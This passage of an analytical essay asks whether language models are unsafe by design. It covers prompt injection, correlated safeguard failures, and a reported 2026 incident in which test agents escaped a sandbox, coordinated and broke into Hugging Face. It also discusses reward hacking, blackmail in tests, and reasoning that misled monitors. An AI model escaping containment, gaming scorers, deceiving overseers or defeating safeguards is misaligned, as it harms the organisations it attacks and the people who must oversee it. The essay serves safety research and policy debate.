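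This is a real advance in finding rare failures, but it gives a lower bound on the probability of harm, and a safety case needs an upper bound. A lower bound can prove that a model is not perfectly safe but not that it is safe enough, and each bound covers a single prompt. Three of the experiments also judged harm crudely, counting any answer that contained one of three listed terms as harmful. An answer that warned that hacking was illegal still counted because it named a common networking program. Nazeri and colleagues conclude that their harmful samples rule out certifying the model as safe. That follows only if safety means a zero probability of harm, and one bad answer in 750,000 about robbing banks might be tolerable.

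An upper bound on risk would be more useful, and *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) offers one. In its system, a second model checks each statement as the language model writes it, and the program rewrites statements that look unsafe. The paper then calculates a limit that the risk will stay below with high probability. But it defines risk by the second model's scores, so the calculation leaves out any kind of harm that model overlooks. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges a similar condition on its guarantees, which hold only if its system has learned the right boundary between safe and unsafe text. The mathematics may be sound in both cases, but someone still has to show that the learned judge of harm is accurate.

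### Instructions and data

Security specialists have a more concrete reason to doubt that anyone can set firm limits on a language model's behaviour. Most programs keep instructions apart from data. When a customer types a name into a well-built website, the database receives the name separately from the command to store it, so it never runs what the customer typed as a command. Web developers learned to do this after years of break-ins that exploited SQL, the language programs use to send commands to databases.

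A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one series of tokens. An outsider who writes part of a document may therefore influence what the model does, an attack known as prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data.

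Developers can try to detect prompt injection attacks, mark which text is data, or train a model to prioritize their instructions. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has no such distinction. They make attacks harder but don't rule them out. He calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as web developers fixed SQL injection.

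Developers have said much the same. In a December 2025 post about its Atlas browser, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved and compared it to scams on the web.

This is among the best-supported arguments that language models are unsafe as a class. The weakness follows from how the models take in text, appears in products from independent companies, and has persisted despite years of work. However, David C writes about current models, and a future design might give instructions a separate channel. The weakness is also harmless in a model that reads only trusted text or has no power to act. He advises companies to assume that an attacker who can get text in front of a model can use every tool the model can use, and to limit those tools with ordinary software. If a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he says, a language model may be the wrong choice.

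### The comparison with human staff

A common reply is that the same standard would bar people from most jobs. Nobody has tested a bank clerk three billion times or written a complete specification of one. An inspector cannot tell whether a clerk is honest by examining their brain. Fraudsters trick clerks into making payments every day, and some people work harder when the boss is watching.

The reply is right that society does not require proof of this kind before it trusts someone. But employers supplement their trust in clerks with spending limits and a second signature for large payments. They also have long experience of how people fail, and a clerk who steals may go to prison. Some of these controls, such as spending limits, transfer easily to an agent, but the threat of prison does not.

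A company that replaces a thousand clerks with a thousand copies of a model also needs stronger evidence about the model than it needed about any one clerk, even if the model makes fewer mistakes on average. A trick that deceives one clerk may not work on the next. But the copies share the same weights, so a trick that works on one will probably work on most of the others, and a fraudster can try them all in an afternoon.

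### Choosing a use that the evidence can support

A developer can also reduce the evidence needed by limiting the harm a failure can do. Suppose the company with the payment agent handles 10,000 invoices a year, and its bank refuses any payment above $500. After 3,000 clean tests on similar invoices, the upper bound on wrong payments is 0.1%, or ten a year. Ten wrong payments would cost at most $5,000, the limit in the company's safety case.

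The calculation still assumes that the tests resemble actual use, and an attacker could break that assumption by sending false invoices. The approved list of accounts guards against this, and the company can check the list without understanding the model. So it is possible to make a reasonable safety case for some uses of a language model. The claim that no one can do so is much stronger where a single failure could be catastrophic, or where a developer sells a model for every purpose and cannot say what it will be connected to. Adding safeguards extends the range of acceptable uses, but the safeguards might all fail together.

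### Safety cases from the developers

In September 2026, after its agents had escaped from test environments, OpenAI proposed to take on part of the burden of proof. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on their most advanced models. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers would review each safety argument, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would also be held accountable for the argument in their performance reviews.

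OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unplanned complexity. OpenAI thus largely concedes the engineers' point about present models, but not that the problem is permanent.

The proposal is also incomplete. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only training by reinforcement learning, whereas the safety cases that Feakins and colleagues criticised considered only the release of a finished model. A full safety case would cover both. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted whether even the complete plan would be enough, but thought it would be far better than current practice.

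By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence throughout training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) admits that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during research it depends heavily on restricting what models can reach. OpenAI had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that its internal standards can stop a release. But it did so on evidence of danger, because testers had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its instructions. A stricter test of the new policy would be whether OpenAI holds back a model that shows no sign of danger but lacks a convincing safety case.

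At the end of that month, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared safety standards across the industry. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their systems passed each of a series of capability thresholds. Nuclear regulators apply the same rule, which puts the burden of proof on the maker. But a nuclear operator has to convince an outside regulator with the power to refuse, while OpenAI's training guidelines would give the veto to managers who work for OpenAI.

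## The reply that safety depends on how a model is deployed

A company can make a payment agent much less dangerous without changing the model by having its bank refuse large transfers. Some researchers go further and argue that "safe" and "unsafe" don't describe models, because the same model can be dangerous with one set of permissions and harmless with another. On this view, anyone who calls all language models unsafe is judging the wrong thing.

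### One email, two uses

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this argument in their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. It appeared in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for an email that warns an employee of an urgent deadline and tells her to open an attachment. The sender may be her payroll office or a criminal who has hidden malware in the attachment. The text is the same either way, and the model has no access to the attachment. To avoid writing any fraudulent emails, it would have to refuse to write emails at all, which would also stop people from using it for marketing.

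Narayanan and Kapoor find the same difficulty in biology, where most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask concern ordinary laboratory work. They also find it in propaganda, and cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts had about 50 times the effect of false ones. A model that never wrote a false sentence could still summarise true news stories for a propagandist, who would then add the misleading context.

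This objection is deeper than the complaint that attackers can trick a model into ignoring its guardrails, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as potentially fixable. Here nobody has to trick the model, because the request doesn't contain the information that separates fraud from marketing, and better training can't supply it. They would put most defences where the harm happens, using tools such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message. A company that hosts a model can also review hundreds of past requests from one account, which is much easier than judging each request as it arrives.

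If safety depended entirely on deployment, no class of AI systems could be called safe or unsafe in itself. "Language models are unsafe" would be like "this rope is too short", which is neither true nor false until someone says what the rope is for.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not go that far, since they accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They first listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the subject consented. They added that many developers refuse all requests for nude images anyway and that this is a worthwhile trade-off. Refusal can therefore be useful even when a model lacks the context, but it also blocks harmless requests, and much less is lost by refusing to produce nude images than by refusing to write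 emails. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, similarly argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it.

Their essay is also mainly about misuse. They think the argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in a way its developers did not intend. An agent working through a long task often has the context that the email-writing chatbot lacked. If it uses a method that its instructions forbid, missing information does not explain the failure.

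In a longer 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor extended their case to loss of control. They compared AI to earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which took decades to change how people work. They argued that companies will not let a system make important decisions until it has performed reliably in less critical jobs, and that people can keep control by ordinary means such as monitoring and limited permissions. In a 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan stood by this view "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that rapidly improve themselves.

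### Safe AI and safe use of AI

Safety engineers reach a similar conclusion from Leveson's thesis that reliability and safety are different properties. Dobbe argues that choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe. Engineers have to analyse the hazards of the whole system, including the people it affects and the institutions that run it.

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, turn the idea that safety depends on deployment into a method for machinery. They give the example of a car that uses AI to keep its distance from the traffic ahead. If the AI misjudges a gap and a collision is close, a separate system built from radar and simple rules stops the car. The passengers have an annoying ride, but the AI's mistake is now a problem of reliability rather than safety.

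For a chemical plant, Winther and Fredriksen would keep the old control program and install the AI beside it. In every control cycle, a monitor checks the state of the plant and chooses whether the AI or the old program controls the next one. An independent safety function can still shut everything down. Because the safety argument does not depend on what goes on inside the AI, the AI can keep learning while it runs the plant. Fixed rules could also be used to check the AI's outputs, but they would reject any output cleverer than their writers had expected.

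The method works only if the AI cannot interfere with its safeguards. Where a plant has no independent safety function, engineers must show that the monitor will notice trouble in time and that the old program can then recover. They must also show that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old program fail. This is plausible for a controller that can only open and close valves, but much harder to show for an agent that writes and runs its own software. Winther and Fredriksen confine their argument to physical systems, where instruments can measure how close the system is to danger, whereas no instrument shows how close a conversation is to fraud.

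Claims about a class of systems can still be meaningful under the system-safety argument. Transport regulators classify nitroglycerine as an explosive without knowing which lorry will carry it. It can be carried safely, but it needs precautions in almost any lorry. Similarly, a critic can claim that every language model of a certain kind needs precautions that most users will not take, or that no one yet knows how to provide.

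### When safeguards fail together

Developers usually rely on several layers of protection, such as training the model to refuse, a second program that checks its actions, and a barrier around the computer it uses. Suppose three layers each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if the same problem causes every failure, all three fail together one time in ten, so the second and third layers add no protection.

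Most real cases lie in between. Let c be the probability that a shared cause defeats every layer at once, and keep each layer's overall failure rate at one in ten. When the shared cause is absent, each layer then fails with probability q = (0.1 − c)/(1 − c), and the probability that all three fail is

P = c + (1 − c)q³

| Chance of a shared cause | Three layers all fail | Four layers all fail |
|---|---|---|
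| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 500 | about 1 in 900 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 93 | about 1 in 99 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

If a shared cause of failure arises only one time in 100, three layers of safeguards are about eleven times weaker than they look, and adding a fourth barely helps. Engineers therefore put much of their effort into keeping safeguards separate, for example by giving them different power supplies.

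A capable agent may itself be the shared cause of failure. Unlike a flood or a power cut, an agent trying to get past its safeguards will look for the weak point in each, and it can try repeatedly. If it had to beat all three layers in a single attempt, it would need 1,000 attempts on average. If it can keep the ground it gains, it needs about ten attempts at each layer, or thirty in all. The figure of one in 1,000 applies to layers that fail by accident and is a poor guide to how well they withstand an attack.

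A layer that is itself a model may fail to detect the same dangers as the agent whose actions it reviews, because the two may have had much the same training. The old control program in Winther and Fredriksen's plant shares no training with the AI it replaces.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the most the models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the agents ran code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

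OpenAI also let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

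Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join in the longer they worked.

The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online so that they could cheat. Wijk and colleagues think the attack had more to do with learning how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers. Their written reasoning shows that they were looking for ways to fool the scorer, which they expected to disqualify anyone who had not used the permitted method, although they were wrong about what it checked.

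Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway, largely because they expected it to help the other agents. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack soon took part. Fortune (2026) had suggested in July, before either report, that the models might not have considered what they were doing to be cheating, but the transcripts make this hard to believe.

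These findings should be treated with some caution. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. They caught it making errors and, because the same model had taken part in the attack, could not rule out that it had misled them. This is a small example of a safeguard that shares a weakness with the thing it guards against.

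### How much the surroundings mattered

The best evidence for the deployment argument is a test OpenAI ran afterwards. It gave models the same kind of task but added the instructions and software that surround its commercial products. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also found a reviewing model it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. A newer system that monitors agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

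If the result holds up, the same model can be over 100 times more dangerous in one setting than in another, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But OpenAI was testing its own products and already knew what kind of behaviour to look for. A hundredfold reduction may also be too small when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once. It would cut the 700 attackers to seven, and in July one agent's discovery was enough to draw in hundreds of others.

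There is also plenty of evidence of organisational failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were already misusing an internal service. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of that service. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, one day before the events that led to the break-in. Dobbe's approach is designed to catch such failures, which a study of the model alone would miss.

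The break-in, however, fits poorly with one part of *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor expect systems to prove themselves in minor jobs before anyone trusts them with important ones. The research model had no job and did its damage during the testing meant to show whether a model could be trusted, so a test environment needs its own safety analysis.

OpenAI now wants each of its security goals to depend on several independent controls, so that agents would have to defeat all of them at once. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. In effect, they are saying that the agents may cause whatever controls a company adds to fail together.

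### LeCun's diagnosis and Bengio's

"Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," LeCun told Forlini in an interview for Fortune. He called the environments, known as sandboxes, "leaky and horribly designed". *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun also called the incidents "totally preventable" and said that many AI companies lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

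Bengio, writing in TIME, instead blames reinforcement learning for rewarding any method that reaches the goal, allowed or not.

LeCun's first sentence does not fit the evidence. The agents had instructions to use only one specific weakness in each target program, with a warning that any other approach would fail. OpenAI plainly had not asked them to break into another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". LeCun could reply that the agents were asked to pass a hacking test, and they hacked. But then "what they've been asked to do" would cover almost anything that might raise their scores, which is very close to Bengio's complaint.

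OpenAI's review of the training also supports Bengio's view. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common during the training runs behind the incident. Attempts to probe off-limits systems also became more common in at least one of those runs. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

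That evidence supports Bengio's account of how the behaviour arose, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is unavoidable. The agent earned its reward because of a flaw in the exercise, and OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the tricks it has found. Bengio expects that developers will always miss some. OpenAI partly supports him, saying that the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

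The two diagnoses are compatible, because the break-in required both a leaky sandbox and agents that tried to get out of it rather than give up on impossible tasks. Which defect deserves more attention depends on how people will use the models next. For a model that stays in a laboratory, a better sandbox may be enough. A company that connects an agent to its email, its customers' records and the web has no sandbox to repair, because the agent needs that access to do its job.

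### Similar incidents at other developers

Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed incidents with their own agents in 2026. In July, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. By early September, Furze's *Rogue AI* (2026) listed three large developers that had admitted within a fortnight that their models had broken into other people's systems.

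One careless team is unlikely to explain similar incidents at four companies, but the fault could lie in either the models or the tests, because the companies both train and test their agents in similar ways. OpenAI's agents were working with reduced safeguards on tasks that rewarded breaking into software, and some of those tasks were impossible. Other developers who run the same kind of test will see similar incidents even if their agents behave well everywhere else.

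Some cases happened outside such tests, so misconfigured tests can't explain them. Furze mentions an Australian who lost a place on a gym waiting list to somebody else's AI assistant, and a government in the Asia-Pacific region that lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents. He does not regard any of these cases as rogue AI. Neither of these two requires a model with goals of its own. The assistant was presumably acting for its user, and if a person directed the swarm, the theft was an ordinary crime committed with a new tool.

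According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented a broader set of 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Without the total number of runs, it is unclear whether the rate is alarming, as 44 in a thousand would be, or tolerable for many uses, as 44 in a billion might be. Companies that search their records harder will also find more incidents.

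Controlled comparisons would be more informative than further incidents. Researchers should count attempted escapes as well as successful ones, because counting only successes can understate a dangerous tendency when the barrier is strong and overstate it when the barrier is weak.

| Comparison | Result that suggests a fault of the class | Result that suggests a fault of the tests |
|---|---|---|
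| Agents from all four developers in one well-built environment | Most of them try to get out | Attempts are rare, or come from one developer's agents |
| The same agents on solvable and impossible tasks | They break rules on both | They break rules only on impossible tasks |
| The same agents in tests and in ordinary office work | Similar rates of rule-breaking | Much less in ordinary work |

In the second comparison, OpenAI's figures suggest that impossible tasks provoked much of the rule-breaking. A developer can remove such tasks from a test, but an agent will meet them in an office, where files go missing, passwords expire and the only person who can approve a payment may be away. An agent that breaks rules only when it is stuck would still be dangerous in many jobs.

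METR wants independent experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and examine their training data. Wijk and colleagues did not have that access at OpenAI. The agreed scope of their investigation did not include how the behaviour arose in training. They also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said that model was no longer available to its own researchers either.

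## The reply that language models can be aligned

A company that cannot keep its agent in a sandbox needs an agent that won't misuse its access. Some researchers think developers can build such an agent through alignment, which means training a model to pursue the aims its developers and users intend. They accept that models have lied, cheated and broken rules, but blame particular training choices, which developers can change, rather than anything all language models share.

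### Human concepts and fine-tuning

Russell worries that nobody can write down everything people care about. Defenders of alignment reply that nobody has to, because a model cannot predict human writing well without learning roughly what people mean by honesty, cheating and harm. Developers then have the easier task of fine-tuning the model to strengthen some of its existing tendencies and weaken others. If the model also writes out its reasoning before it acts, people can read that reasoning to check whether the training worked.

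Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published a confident early version of this reply, *AI is easy to control*, in 2023. They stressed that developers can adjust every weight in a network directly and run many controlled experiments on it, which nobody can do with a person. Byrnes (2023) reports in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, though he is much more pessimistic. Developers still don't know what most of the weights do. They can fine-tune a network without that knowledge, but they need a reliable way to recognise good behaviour.

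A model can also learn a norm without following it. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was unethical and joined in anyway. They had learned the human concepts, but fine-tuning had not made them act on them, so the case for alignment depends mainly on what fine-tuning can do.

### Leike's optimism

In 2023, while at OpenAI, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever wrote that existing alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence, in a passage quoted in MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. Leike, now an alignment researcher at Anthropic, was more hopeful by January 2026, when he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem "increasingly looks solvable".

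Leike concedes that the early models with heavy reinforcement learning were worrying. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 lied often, and most such models would blackmail people in tests to avoid being replaced. Anthropic responded to the blackmail with some examples of good conduct, new reinforcement-learning tasks and artificial data for training the reward. Leike reports that the blackmail rate fell to "essentially 0" with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and stayed there. This result counts against LawZero's view that blackmail is a sign of a drive that developers cannot patch.

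Leike's broader evidence comes from automated audits. In each audit, one model tries to make the model under test misbehave by putting it in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people, and another model judges the transcript. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved markedly between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. Leike calls the audits very imperfect but the best measure available.

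Leike doubts that the models only seem to have improved because they have become better at recognising audits. When Anthropic removed a set of training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, the model became less aware and behaved better. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test would be expected to behave worse, though other changes during training may have contributed to the improvement.

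Leike adds in a footnote that it would be "pretty easy" to make an evil version of Claude that was just as capable. Fine-tuning can produce bad conduct as readily as good. The ease of alignment therefore does not stop a developer, or a thief with a copy of the weights, from making a harmful model.

He also says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what today's models produce. For superhuman models, he plans to build an AI researcher about as good as the best people at alignment, make sure it is trustworthy, and let it work on the harder problem. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, similarly calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but does not treat the problem as solved.

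*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models have become better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the risk is rising for this reason. For example, if a new model breaks rules a tenth as often as the old one but companies give it 100 times as many tasks, the number of violations rises tenfold.

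### Anthropic's automated researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do the repairs. They chose ten failures that researchers already knew how to measure:

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise |
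| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage |
| Deception | States under pressure what it privately knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly |
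| Reward hacking | Pursues a score instead of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, use it to train a small open model for about half an hour and receive a score. The agents could not see the test questions or train the small model on a stronger model's answers.

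The score measured how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed. If a model scores b on a benchmark before training and s afterwards, and a perfect score is 1, the fraction closed is (s − b)/(1 − b). A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%.

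Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains mostly held up in automated audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so a narrow repair can teach a model to pass a test without changing much else.

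The agents' methods support the idea that fine-tuning selects among existing tendencies. About three-quarters of the methods built their training data partly from the small model's own output. To reduce sycophancy, for example, nearly all the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the gap in an audit covering all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72% and still fell well short of a perfect score. The early version had already received some alignment training, so the examples were not solely responsible for its result.

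Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to devise a method and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' best methods beat the researchers' on all seven failures the researchers attempted, but each was the best of about 150 attempts. The comparison is better evidence of how much effort it takes to find a repair than of whether one exists.

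The repairs may have made the models less useful. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. But their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points, and the instruction-following score fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

The study did not test whether the repairs last after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is the most important omission, because Bengio blames reinforcement learning for much of the problem. It also did not cover failures that appear only when an agent works for days.

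### Anthropic's ratings of its own models

A system card is a developer's description of a new model and the tests run on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, rates the risk of significant harm from misaligned actions by its models as "very low", though higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic made this judgement itself and ran most of the tests, while the UK AI Security Institute and others ran some.

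Anthropic based the rating for Opus 5 partly on its earlier rating of Claude Fable 5. It had rated the risk from Fable 5 as very low, and it judged that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and no worse aligned. It based its judgement about alignment on tens of thousands of test transcripts, a scan of 15% of the model's reinforcement-learning transcripts, and monitoring of the model's use inside the company. In that monitoring, Anthropic found Opus 5 trying to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses, always to finish a user's task.

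Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 shows the kind of argument behind such ratings. Anthropic argues that it had little reason to expect the model to have dangerous goals, that its tests found none, and that the model could not have undermined those tests. The last claim relies partly on the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. This support will weaken as models become more reliable, even if their aims stay the same.

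The Opus 5 card also contains some of the best evidence that developers can reduce a weakness that critics call inherent. In a test of prompt injection against agents using a web browser, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 but only 3.7% of the time against Opus 5. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, none succeeded against Opus 5. Without them, Mythos 5 did almost as badly as Opus 4.8 despite being more capable, which suggests that resistance depends on how developers train a model and doesn't automatically come with greater capability.

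Before Anthropic added safeguards, attackers succeeded at least once against Opus 5 in 13 of 40 scenarios in a coding test that allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Refinement is making successful attacks much rarer, as it did jet engine failures, but a persistent attacker can still succeed.

Less than six weeks after the Opus 5 card, Anthropic changed its rating to "low rather than very low" in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It cited the uncertainty created by incidents in which its models had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. One of those incidents dated from January, so the models had already done the things that later made Anthropic less confident. Anthropic admitted in a later assessment that its audits before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. A "very low" rating evidently reflected what the company had found so far.

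### When written reasoning misleads

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers have people or other models monitor it. The monitoring works only if the reasoning is legible (a reader can follow it) and faithful (it reflects what led to the answer or action).

Monitoring often works. Chen and colleagues used a monitor to search their agents' transcripts and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model for scoring, hoping for a better result. One wrote that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Anthropic thinks its monitor caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but it warns that future models may not.

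Mythos 5 provides the clearest counterexample. During one of the incidents, it attacked real systems while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted these statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It later reran the model from various points in the transcript with altered evidence. Given clearer evidence that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

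Anthropic withdrew its earlier explanation and concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task. It also found that one of its new monitors would have missed the attack, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor too. A separate filter for cyberattacks would have blocked the attack.

Unfaithful reasoning was less common in Opus 5 than before, but illegible reasoning was more common than in Opus 4.8. Anthropic also found cases where the model's internal activity represented that it was being graded, but its written reasoning did not mention this. Developers could make matters worse by rewarding reasoning that looks innocent, since training might then produce a model that misbehaves while its reasoning looks innocent.

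### Failures nobody has found

GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI shelved in September 2026, was more deceptive than its predecessor, so alignment does not improve automatically from one model to the next. But testers found the deception before the public could use the model. The case for alignment will be stronger if OpenAI can fix the problem with ordinary training and keep the model's abilities, while having to undo the training that made it more capable would strengthen the evidence for Bengio's view.

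Defenders of alignment can refute the claim that current methods can't produce a safe language model by showing that a single model is safe for a stated use. Repairs show that next-token prediction and reinforcement learning don't make particular failures unavoidable, but not that the repaired model is safe. Developers fix the failures their tests reveal, so they could have the same record of repairs whether few or many failures remained.

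Developers could estimate how many failures remain undiscovered with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams search a model independently. One finds 30 kinds of failure, the other finds 20, and 15 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's failures, so its 20 are probably about half of all the failures, which would make 40 in total (30 × 20/15). The teams have found 35 between them, so about five remain. If only five failures were on both lists, the estimated total would be 120, and 75 would remain.

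The estimate is too low if both teams look in the same places. Automated audits are especially prone to this, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge in Chen and colleagues' main audits. Audits of a single agent may also miss how agents behave in groups. Anthropic has found that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone.

A defender could also show that repairs spread to failures nobody was trying to fix. Chen and colleagues held back some benchmarks, but these measured the same failures the agents were working on. A harder test would be to repair nine kinds of failure and see whether a tenth became rarer.

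Anthropic's incidents offer a rough version of this test. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released Opus 5 six days before it disclosed the first incidents, so it probably had not trained the model against them specifically, though Anthropic had already seen milder forms of the same behaviour. That 30% rate is far too high for most uses, although both newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

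Leike hopes that automated researchers will eventually find and fix what people miss. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to improve when no benchmark exists. A reader commenting on Leike's essay adds that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Chen and colleagues' agents did tend to produce similar ideas, and 98% of their methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic technique. Leike answers that people will be able to check the work of a human-level AI researcher because alignment research is their own field. That check would be much weaker if the AI's written reasoning could mislead them, as Mythos 5's did.

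## Whether impossibility theorems settle the question

Experiments on today's models can't show that every future model will fail, or that a repaired model has no undiscovered failures. A theorem could cover every possible language model, because it holds for anything that satisfies its premises, including models nobody has built. Researchers have proved several theorems about what language models can never do, but these may not settle whether the models are unsafe by design. A theorem may concern mistakes rather than harm, rest on premises that the models in use don't satisfy, or apply equally to every other kind of AI.

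### Behaviour that a prompt can bring back

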